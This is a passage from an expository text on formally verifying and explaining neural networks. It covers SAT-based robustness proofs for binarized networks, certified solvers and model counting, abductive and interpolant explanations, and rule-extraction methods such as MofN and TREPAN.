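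The changes to training sped up solving even more. Removing connections from a network makes it easier to verify, but the usual method leaves most of the connections in the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Jia and Rinard spread the removals evenly over the layers. On a small MNIST network, the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002, while accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%. For larger networks they also penalised high values of b during training, because a neuron is more predictable when its threshold is far from half its inputs. On MNIST this reduced the average solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 35.2%.

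They compared their networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same layout. Each cell below lists the binarized network first. "Proved robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
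|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (small networks) | 97.4% / 98.7% | 89.3% / 94.3% | 0.016 / 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 (large networks) | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% | 0.12 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (small networks) | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% | 0.027 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (large networks) | 35.0% / 42.8% | 22.6% / 19.8% | 0.18 / 422 |

The binarized networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify. Differences between the computers used may explain some of the speedup, but hardly most of it. The binarized networks lose about one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST and 8 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already low. Few people would accept the CIFAR-10 loss in exchange for a proof.

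The binarized networks have more images proved robust in two rows, but those leads could be due to solver timeouts. The solver for the large real-valued networks ran out of time on 24.1% of the MNIST images and 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. If those images were robust, the real-valued networks would be ahead in both rows.

Comparing exact checks with attacks gives a better argument for them. Researchers usually estimate robustness by running an attack that follows the network's gradients and counting the images on which it fails. For Jia and Rinard's small MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3, such an attack failed on 80.7% of the images, but only 66.4% were actually robust. The solver reached a definite result for every image, so for about one image in seven, the attack had missed a change that caused a misclassification.

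Binarized networks also avoid a problem with rounding. Verifiers for real-valued networks usually model the network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers. Jia and Rinard cite work that used this mismatch to fool networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

### Checking the solver

If a solver returns a counterexample, we can run the classifier on it to check it. If the solver reports that none exists, we have to trust it, and verification programs sometimes make mistakes. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that tools in the annual competition for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers.

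Their solver, like Jia and Rinard's, handles the constraints of binarized networks directly, but it also writes out a proof that a separate, formally verified program checks step by step. Their benchmark has 960 robustness questions, and in 125 of them no input fools the network. With a limit of 500 seconds per question, their tools produced and checked proofs for 124 of the 125, while a leading SAT solver working on clauses managed 77. The proof checking also exposed a bug in their solver that conventional testing would have had trouble finding.

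Even so, these networks are small. Yang and colleagues say that the earlier solver-based methods were limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons, and that handling the constraints directly raises the limit to thousands. Other verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's possible outputs. They handle much larger networks, including real-valued ones, but had no fully verified proof checker when Yang and colleagues wrote.

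### Counting the violations

In the other 835 questions of that benchmark, at least one input fools the network. Yang and colleagues regard this as normal for a model trained on data. A yes-or-no answer is therefore uninformative, because it doesn't distinguish a network with three bad inputs from one with three billion. *Model counting* is more useful because it computes how many valuations satisfy a formula. Logicians call each satisfying valuation a "model".

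For the college, we can count the applicants whose decision would change if only F changed. There are two among the 16 possible applicants, or one in eight.

Listing all the solutions of a formula with hundreds of variables is impractical, but a program can estimate their number by repeatedly halving the set. It picks about half the variables at random and adds the constraint that an odd number of them are true (or an even number, also chosen at random). Roughly half of the solutions satisfy this constraint. The program adds more such constraints until only a few solutions remain, then counts those. If 6 solutions remain after 10 constraints, the estimate is 6 · 2¹⁰ = 6,144. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%, which is crude but enough to distinguish a few solutions from billions. They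 obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the earlier method, which was based on clauses.

The benchmark comes from Teodora Baluta and colleagues, who in 2019 used counting to measure networks' robustness, fairness and vulnerability to hidden triggers planted in training.

Checking fairness between groups requires counting. The college admits four of the eight repeat applicants and three of the eight first-time applicants, so if all 16 applicants are equally likely, the admission rates are 50% and 37.5%. Justicia, a verifier that Bishwamitra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel published in 2021, computes such gaps with *stochastic SAT*. In this extension of SAT, some variables are random, with given probabilities, and the solver chooses values for the others. If the ordinary features are random and the solver chooses the protected ones, it can find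 the groups with the highest and lowest chances of a yes.

Group rates can reveal unfairness that the independence check misses. Suppose the college admits exactly those who pass the exam and have work experience, E ∧ W. This rule ignores F, so it passes the independence check. But if everyone with work experience has applied before (the constraint W → ¬F), the college admits no first-time applicants and two of the eight kinds of repeat applicant. Conversely, groups can have equal rates even when F decides individual cases.

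Compiling a network into a circuit allows exact counts. Darwiche reports on two networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. They have the same architecture and differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Their accuracies are similar, 98.2% and 96.9%. Each network's circuit made it possible to calculate how many pixels one has to flip to change the decision, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The average was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other. For the less robust network, 13 flips are enough to change the decision on any image, while the other needs 27 for at least one image.

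The two classifiers would have looked nearly equal on a test set. But almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images look like random noise, so an average over them may be a poor measure of robustness on digits. Every count, like the probabilistic reasons, depends on how one weights the inputs.

### Models that are formulas from the start

Instead of translating a network into logic after training, one can train a model that already consists of logical parts.

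A *logic-gate network* replaces neurons with two-input gates such as AND, OR and XOR. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 Boolean functions of two variables, which has a slope that gradient descent can follow. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, leaving an ordinary Boolean circuit. Encoding this circuit takes only a few short clauses per gate and no counters. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, give a SAT encoding for checking global robustness and fairness in such networks. They tested it on five datasets and concluded that the networks are easy to verify and still predict well.

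*Truth-table networks* are built from small units that use ordinary arithmetic but each read only a few binary inputs. A unit with nine inputs has 512 possible input combinations, so one can run it on all of them, write down its truth table and turn that into a formula. The arithmetic inside the unit can be arbitrarily complicated, because the table records only the output for each combination.

*Tsetlin machines* learn a list of terms for each class, such as E ∧ ¬F, without using gradients. Some terms vote for the class and others against it. For every term and every literal, a small automaton controls whether the term includes the literal, and rewards and penalties during training adjust this choice. Each term is readable by itself, but the classifier's decision is a vote over perhaps thousands of them. This vote is again a kind of cardinality constraint, so a solver may still have a hard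 problem, and a reader may still not see what the classifier does as a whole.

All three designs are easy to translate into logic, but the resulting satisfiability problem can still be hard, because any Boolean circuit can be written as a logic-gate network and deciding whether a circuit can output true is NP-complete. Whether verification is quick depends on the classifier that training produces, as it did for Jia and Rinard.

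### Proving the wrong thing

A proof covers only the property as written. The MNIST proofs cover changes of a few grey levels per pixel. They don't cover moving the digit slightly to the left or writing it with a thicker pen, which a reader would barely notice but which changes some pixels from white to black. It would be better to prove that the network recognises every handwritten 7, but that requires a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a 7, and anyone who had such a formula wouldn't need to train a network. For tasks like this, people therefore verify partial properties that they can state.

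A mistake in the statement can also make a proof worthless without any visible sign. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into the proof language Lean. One system received a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Its translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true, and the false claim becomes provable.

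The same thing can happen with a classifier. If two domain constraints contradict each other, no valuation satisfies both, so every search for a counterexample fails and the solver "proves" any property we check. We can detect this error by running the solver on the constraints alone. A constraint that is too strong and excludes some real applicants can still pass this test, and only someone who knows the applicants can spot it.

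A classifier can also fail in ways that a proof about its formula doesn't cover. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* points out that a proof rules out a mismatch between a program and its specification, but not one between the specification and the world. Errors can also occur in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a verified version of the compression library zlib on large numbers of generated inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. A proof about a binarized network likewise doesn't cover the camera or the code that prepares the image.

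Writing proofs, meanwhile, now takes much less human work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points used for testing, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

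This result concerned ordinary software, not learned weights. One can state the property "the program doesn't crash" for almost any code without knowing what the code is for. A similar proof for software that runs an image classifier would guarantee that the software always returns an answer, but not that any answer is correct.

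## How far do exact explanations scale to neural networks?

The deletion algorithm runs a solver once for every feature, and for a neural network each run has to verify a property of the whole network. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one explanation takes 784 runs. The runs also tend to get harder, because every pixel the algorithm frees adds inputs that the next run has to cover. Under the original definition, a freed pixel can take any value from black to white, whereas the robustness proofs for binarized networks allowed changes of only a few grey levels.

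### Guarantees over the whole feature space

Marques-Silva remarked that there has been no observable improvement in computing such unrestricted explanations since the first experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues. Two papers from 2026 test this remark by speeding up the original method without changing the explanations it returns.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows that explanation time rises steeply with network depth. On a dataset with 14 features, the original method took 32 seconds to explain a set of instances for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 150 seconds with three such layers, and 6,156 seconds with four.

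Their remedy, domain slicing, cuts the range of a feature in half and checks the halves separately. A set of features is sufficient over the full range exactly when it is sufficient over both halves, so the guarantee stays the same. Within one half, some ReLU neurons are always on or always off, so the solver no longer needs a Boolean variable for them. Cutting three randomly chosen features reduced the 6,156 seconds to 3,867. The time fell from 3,318 seconds to 1,974 on a heart disease dataset, but rose from 463 seconds to 626 on a hepatitis dataset, where the cuts fixed hardly any neurons as on or off. Slicing never helped for networks with two hidden layers.

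Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try a cheap test before each run of the solver. In their example, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The network has two hidden neurons and one score for each of two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score of class A = h₁ + h₂
- score of class B = h₁ − h₂

For the instance x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, so the network predicts A. To check whether x₂ matters, we let it vary over its whole range. Then h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding and subtracting these intervals puts A's score between 1.1 and 1.7 and B's between 0.4 and 1.0. A's lowest possible score is above B's highest, so we can drop x₂ without running the solver.

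The intervals are wider than necessary because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently. A's score is actually 1.4 for every value of x₂, because x₂ cancels out. In a larger network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer. If the two classes' intervals overlap, the test is inconclusive and the solver still has to run, though with tighter bounds and fewer Boolean variables.

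For a network with six layers of 12 neurons and digit images with 64 features, this reduced the time for 180 explanations from 3,505 seconds to 376. On MNIST, with six layers of eight neurons, the time per image fell from 459 seconds to 126. Smaller networks often became slower to explain. With four layers of eight neurons, the time per MNIST image rose from 73 seconds to 122. The solver accounted for almost none of the remaining time, so a faster implementation of the interval calculations might help.

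Marques-Silva's statement is therefore too strong about speed. Labbaf and colleagues also computed unrestricted abductive explanations for a network with 50 hidden neurons and 13 features in 0.08 seconds each. His statement is more accurate about size, since no network in the two 2026 papers has more than 100 neurons, and taking a minute or two to explain each handwritten digit is still slow.

### Guarantees near the instance

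Most recent work on larger networks weakens the guarantee instead. A *distance-restricted* abductive explanation only has to hold close to the instance v. It is a minimal set X of features such that

for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The user chooses the distance ε and the way of measuring it. For images, it is usually the largest change to any single pixel.

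For the college, we can measure distance by counting the features that differ. With ε = 1, at most one of Greg's features may change, and only failing the exam would get him rejected, so {E} is sufficient. With ε = 2, the applicants considered include the first-time applicant with no work experience, and the explanations are again {E, F} and {E, W}. {E} alone doesn't guarantee admission for applicants who differ from Greg in two features.

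An *adversarial example* is an input that is within distance ε of the instance but gets a different class. A set X of features is sufficient, in the restricted sense, exactly when every adversarial example changes at least one feature in X. Each step of the deletion algorithm is therefore a robustness check with some features held fixed, which existing verification programs can carry out. In 2024 Marques-Silva concluded that computing these explanations is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of checks, which depends on the number of features.

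Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva linked explanations to adversarial examples through hitting sets in 2019. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, show that the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations still holds when both consider only inputs within a given distance of the original. The features that an adversarial example changes always include a distance-restricted contrastive explanation. Conversely, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that when distance is the number of changed features, a contrastive explanation with k features guarantees an adversarial example at distance k.

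This makes ordinary attacks useful for computing explanations. If an attack succeeds by changing a single pixel, that pixel belongs to every explanation, and the program can keep it without a proof. But the link also means that a distance-restricted explanation is about robustness. If the network is robust on an image up to ε, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels, which doesn't mean that the network ignored the image.

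### From VeriX to FAME

VeriX (Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, 2023) runs the deletion algorithm with a neural network verifier in place of a general solver. It first estimates how sensitive the network is to each pixel, then tries to free the pixels in order of sensitivity. Its successor, VeriX+, tests whole blocks of pixels. If a single check shows that a block can be freed, VeriX+ frees all its pixels at once; otherwise it splits the block in half and tries again.

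Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that a search of this kind may need on the order of k·log m checks to find an explanation with k of the m features. The search therefore saves the most checks when explanations are short, but explanations for images usually contain hundreds of pixels.

One can also shrink the network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Shahaf Bassan, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues build a much smaller network whose possible outputs include those of the original. A set of features that guarantees the class in the small network also guarantees it in the original. If the check fails, the small network may be too crude, so the program enlarges it and tries again. A set that is minimal for a reduced network is still sufficient for the original, but it may contain features that the original doesn't need.

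Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that VeriX and VeriX+ depend on the order in which they process the pixels. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. FAME frees many pixels at once and doesn't need an order for this step.

FAME calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help each rival class, and adds these limits up, because freeing every pixel that passes a separate check would be unsound. Greg, for example, would still get in if only F or only W changed, but not if both did. FAME's linear bounds on the network's outputs are tighter than plain intervals but can still overestimate.

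In the paper's example, the predicted class has a margin of 10 over one rival and 20 over another. Freeing the first of three features could use up at most 2 of the first margin and 8 of the second. The second feature could use up 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The program frees the third feature first because it could use up at most 30% of either margin, compared with 40% for the first feature and 70% for the second. It then frees the first feature, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. The second feature stays fixed because freeing it too would bring the first total to 12, above the margin of 10.

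After each round, FAME recalculates the bounds for a smaller set of inputs, in which only a limited number of the remaining pixels may change at once. These bounds are tighter, so FAME can often free more pixels. Once it can free no more this way, VeriX+ can check the remaining pixels exactly.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST digits and German traffic signs, allowing pixel values to change by up to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. Each cell below gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time to compute it, for images on which the network was not robust.

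| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

All of these explanations are sufficient within the chosen distance, but only those in the first and last columns are guaranteed to be minimal. FAME was faster in every row but did not always find smaller sets, contrary to the paper's summary. The networks are also tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, no more than the largest network in the first experiments had, although they distinguish ten classes instead of two.

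The paper's most ambitious test uses ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each colour value could change by at most 2 out of 255. The exact method ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only five or six pixels on average, because the first bounds were so loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

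That leaves 548 pixels in the explanation, more than half the image. The paper reports that the complete procedure, which adds a final pass over single pixels, frees only 241 pixels on average. The final pass can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages presumably come from different sets of images. In both cases, nobody knows how far these explanations are from minimal ones.

### One proof in place of hundreds

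Space explanations still guarantee the class over the whole feature space, but they need not be minimal. Kolárik and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two hidden neurons and three inputs, each between 0 and 4. The network assigns the instance (1, 1, 3) to class 1. The abductive explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, which covers a line of inputs where only x₂ varies. The formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 also guarantees class 1 and covers a solid region that includes this line.

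Labbaf and colleagues get such formulas from Craig's interpolation theorem. Let A state the instance's feature values, and let B describe the network and state that its output is a class other than the predicted one. A and B contradict each other, so by the theorem there is a formula, called a *Craig interpolant*, that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. The only variables they share are the input features, so the interpolant is a condition on the features that is true of the instance and rules out every other class.

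The solver can construct an interpolant from its proof of the contradiction, so one run is enough. That run is also comparatively easy because A fixes every input. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, an explanation took about 10 seconds. Labbaf and colleagues also compared their program with VeriX on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. As the images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply while their program's stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers slowed their program more than it slowed VeriX.

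An MNIST explanation typically consists of 209 inequalities, each of which may involve many pixels. The strictest method of constructing the interpolant returned a formula that fits only the original image, while the loosest returned more than 67,000 inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that the unsimplified formulas are too complicated to read.

### Text classifiers and language models

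Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues extended abductive explanations to text in 2021. Their features are words, which the classifier turns into vectors of numbers. An explanation is a set of words that guarantees the classifier's verdict, for instance that a review is positive, as long as the vectors of the other words stay within a bounded distance of their original values. Many points within that distance are not the vector of any word, so a word may be in the explanation only because of an input that no text could produce.

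Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to encode than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply variables together and apply an exponential function, and linear constraints can only approximate these operations.

Size is the larger obstacle. ResNet-2B is the most complex network that FAME explained, and its layer sizes imply a little over 100,000 weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a million times as many, and some models with downloadable weights have since reached a trillion. If FAME's 32 minutes grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one explanation for GPT-3 would take about a century on the same hardware. That explanation might still be useless, because the bounds get looser with depth and the program might not be able to free anything.

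Another possibility is to train a network to explain itself. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur train networks that output a set of input features along with the class. Training penalises large sets, and also penalises a change of class when the network runs again with the features outside the set altered.

The network learns to produce sets that are usually small and usually sufficient. Training doesn't prove that any particular set is sufficient, because it covers only some of the values that the other features could take. For a network that a verifier can handle, one check can determine whether a proposed set is sufficient, and one more check per feature in the set can determine whether it is minimal. This would still save many checks if the set is small. For a large language model, the set would remain unproved, and it would come from the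 same network whose decision it is supposed to explain.

### What a set of pixels tells a viewer

Even a proved explanation may mean little to a person. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns that explanations can exceed the cognitive limits of human decision makers. Nobody can keep an explanation of 200 separate pixels in mind, and the picture those pixels form often doesn't resemble anything.

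The pixels in an exact explanation sometimes look arbitrary for a good reason. When Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network had classified a digit as a 1 and not a 3, none of the pixel sets they illustrated followed the shape of the 1 exactly. A 1 often fits inside the outline of a 3, so the explanation also needs blank pixels where a 3 would have ink. Those pixels are relevant to the decision, but a viewer who expects the explanation to trace the digit will probably take them for noise.

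Distance-restricted explanations can also mislead. In the ResNet-2B example, 548 pixels of the photograph are highlighted, and the proof covers only changes of up to 2 out of 255 in the other 476, which the eye would hardly notice. Painting those 476 pixels black might well change the class, yet somebody who sees the picture will naturally assume that they don't matter. Any such picture should therefore include the distance. At distances this small, readers can learn more from it about the network's sensitivity to noise than about what the network recognised.

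Space explanations can give a more informative picture. Kolárik and colleagues describe a method that looks for roughly the darkest image that still satisfies the formula. Comparing this image with the original shows a set of pixels that can be darkened together, with proof that the class stays the same. However, the image is only one of the many that the formula covers.

The objection is much weaker when each feature means something by itself. An abductive explanation for the heart attack network lists features such as the patient's age or cholesterol level, which a doctor can compare with medical knowledge. Networks for such data are often small enough for an unrestricted guarantee, so the easiest explanations to read also tend to have the strongest proofs.

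## Can rules be extracted from a trained network?

A doctor who wants to know how the heart attack network classifies patients in general would have to read many abductive explanations. Rule extraction is meant to describe the whole network with a list of rules or a small decision tree. To keep the description short, most methods allow the rules to give different outputs from the network on some inputs.

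Rule extraction has two classic strategies. *Decompositional* methods translate the network into rules unit by unit, working out when each hidden unit turns on and then which hidden units turn the output on. *Pedagogical* methods ignore the weights. They run the network on many inputs and train a rule learner on its outputs instead of the true labels.

### How to judge extracted rules

Three common measures of extracted rules are *accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct class; *fidelity*, the share on which they agree with the network; and *size*, the number of rules or conditions. *Soundness* is a stricter, logical criterion. It requires that whenever an input meets a rule's conditions, the network assigns it the same class as the rule.

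High fidelity doesn't imply soundness. Suppose we describe the college's classifier with the rule "admit everyone who passed the exam" and assume that it rejects everyone else. This description agrees with the classifier on 15 of the 16 valuations, a fidelity of 94%. But the rule isn't sound, because the college rejects one of the eight kinds of applicant who passed. The rule "admit everyone who passed the exam and has good grades" is sound, but it misses three kinds of applicant whom the college admits, so its fidelity is 81%.

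Fidelity also depends on which inputs we count. If only one in a thousand real applicants is of the kind the first rule gets wrong, its fidelity rises to 99.9%, but the rule is still wrong about all of those applicants, who are also the most likely to ask why they were rejected.

### At least M of these N

The most direct way to translate a unit is to list every minimal set of inputs that is enough to turn it on. Suppose a unit has inputs a, b and c with weights 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and a threshold of 1.8. Any two inputs reach the threshold and no single one does, so the list is a ∧ b, a ∧ c and b ∧ c. These lists quickly grow too long to manage. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano used a similar method in 1988 and allowed at most four conditions per rule, but still got more than 400 rules for one output of a network with 23 outputs.

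Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often repeat one pattern, "at least M of these N conditions are true". Their method, MofN, looks for that pattern directly. For the unit above, it works like this:

1. It clusters similar weights, repeatedly joining the two closest clusters until none are closer than 0.25. All three weights end up in one cluster.
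2. It replaces each weight with its cluster's average, which is 1.0.
3. It drops clusters that cannot matter. Here there is only one cluster, and it does matter.
4. It keeps the weights fixed and retrains the thresholds, in case the earlier steps changed when units turn on. In this example 1.8 still works.
5. It writes the unit as a rule, "1.0 × (number of true inputs) is at least 1.8".
6. It removes the arithmetic where possible, which gives "at least 2 of a, b and c".

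The third step does more in Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit with four weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these sums, the small weights never change the unit's output, and the rule is that at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights must be true. The program also drops a cluster if doing so doesn't change the unit's output on any training example, which is riskier because it might change the output on a new input.

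When several clusters remain, the last step may produce more than one rule. Suppose a unit turns on when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This gives three rules, which turn the unit on if at least 2 of B, C, D and E are true, if at least 1 of them and at least 2 of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. If a unit would need more than five rules, the program leaves the weighted sum as it is.

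We can also recover the college's rule from the single unit that computes it. The unit has weights of 3 for E, −1 for F, and 1 each for G and W, and a threshold of 3. Replacing F with its negation changes its weight to 1 and raises the threshold to 4. The unit then turns on exactly when E is true and at least one of ¬F, G and W is true.

Averaging can make a rule unsound. If the threshold of the unit with inputs a, b and c were 1.95, a and b together would no longer reach it, because their weights add up to 1.9. Their averaged weights add up to 2.0, so the rule "at least 2 of 3" would be wrong when only a and b are true. Retraining the thresholds can reduce such errors, but the method does not guarantee that none remain.

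### Rules for recognising DNA

Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, turns rules written by experts into a network, adds extra links with small weights, and trains the network on examples. Each hidden unit therefore starts with a meaning, such as "the region about 35 positions before the gene looks right". MofN assumes that training doesn't change these meanings much, so it reuses the units' original names in the extracted rules.

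They tested it on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, using 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides. The second was to find splice junctions, using 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides. Splice junctions are the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and those it removes when making a protein.

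The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. A version of the older method, which lists sets of inputs, agreed on 87% and 86%, and needed 322 and 364 rules. The nine MofN rules published for promoters replace a network of about 3,000 links. Several still contain weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky". But the rules did reveal something about biology, by showing that the trained network had learned to disregard conditions on the twist of the DNA in the experts' original rules.

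Fidelity was much lower on training examples that the network got wrong, where the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the network for promoters and slightly more accurate for splice junctions, though that difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik think that simplification removes quirks that the network picked up from its training data. That is good if the rules will replace the network, but someone who reads the rules to find out where the network goes wrong will miss most of its errors.

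### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method. TREPAN needs no initial rules and places no conditions on the network's design or training, because it runs the network without inspecting its weights.

TREPAN grows a decision tree whose tests can have the form "at least M of these N conditions". For the college, such a tree needs two tests, E and then "at least 1 of ¬F, G and W", while an ordinary tree needs four. To find a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one.

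An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few training examples reach each node. TREPAN can create more examples by generating random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and running the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

TREPAN next expands the node where fidelity can improve most. It scores each node by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This keeps a small tree faithful on common inputs, but a rare kind of input may never get its own branch.

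Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and compared them with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. The percentages below are for examples not used to train either the networks or the trees.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in the tree (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
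| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congress votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, though the difference was not significant for promoters. This is a good reason to train a network first even if one only wants a tree. The trees are less convincing as descriptions of the networks. On promoters, the tree's prediction differed from its network's on one example in seven, and the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network.

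TREPAN's made-up examples are also a weakness, because it draws the value of each feature separately and so ignores most connections between features. If everyone with work experience has applied to the college before, some of the made-up applicants will have work experience but no earlier application, and the tree may include tests to classify these impossible applicants.

### Extraction with a guarantee

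Sound rules can be extracted by running the network on every valuation and writing a rule for each positive output. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the result is usually as hard to understand as the network. In one of their examples, a network with five inputs and five outputs produced 72 rules, which they reduced to five.

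If the classifier is monotonic, as the college's is once we replace F with "has applied before", a better order of queries avoids most of the redundancy. We start with the applicant for whom nothing is true, then try those for whom one thing is true, then two, and so on. We write a rule only for admitted applicants whom no earlier rule covers. This gives three rules, which are the prime implicants of the admission formula. Lehmann and colleagues prove that, for monotonic networks, the procedure always finds the unique smallest set of rules. For other networks, there may be no unique smallest set. Either way, the procedure takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

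*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) also uses an ordering of the inputs to skip queries. Suppose we ask about an applicant who has everything except a passed exam. The college rejects this person, so it must also reject the other seven kinds of applicant who failed. We then ask about someone who has passed the exam but has nothing else, whom the college also rejects. Three more queries, one for each rule, settle the rest, so five queries are enough for all 16 cases. The resulting rules are sound and *complete*, meaning that they cover every applicant who gets in.

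Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. In other networks, an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, so no single ordering works for the whole network. They show that these networks still contain regular parts. They extract rules from each part and combine them so that the result stays sound.

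The combination needs care because real hidden units aren't simply on or off. Suppose we count a hidden unit as on if its activation is above 0.5, and an output unit turns on when the activations of two hidden units sum to more than 1.5. The rule "if both are on, the output is on" would hold if every "on" unit had an activation of 1, but it fails when both activations are 0.6, because they sum to only 1.2. Requiring an activation of at least 0.8 for "on" makes the rule sound, but it then misses some inputs that do turn the output on.

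Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity on standard examples and real applications. But an ordering can't remove the exponential worst case. If the output turns on when at least 10 of 20 inputs are true, a list of ordinary rules needs a separate rule for each of the 184,756 sets of 10 inputs.

Another approach is to find rules by any method and check them afterwards. In 1995, Thrun introduced validity interval analysis, which propagates ranges of values through a network. Craven and Shavlik note that the method can verify an M-of-N rule but doesn't include a way to search for short lists of rules. For a binarized network, a SAT solver can check a rule exactly. For the rule "admit everyone who passed the exam", the solver would return the one exception, and we could add a condition that excludes it.

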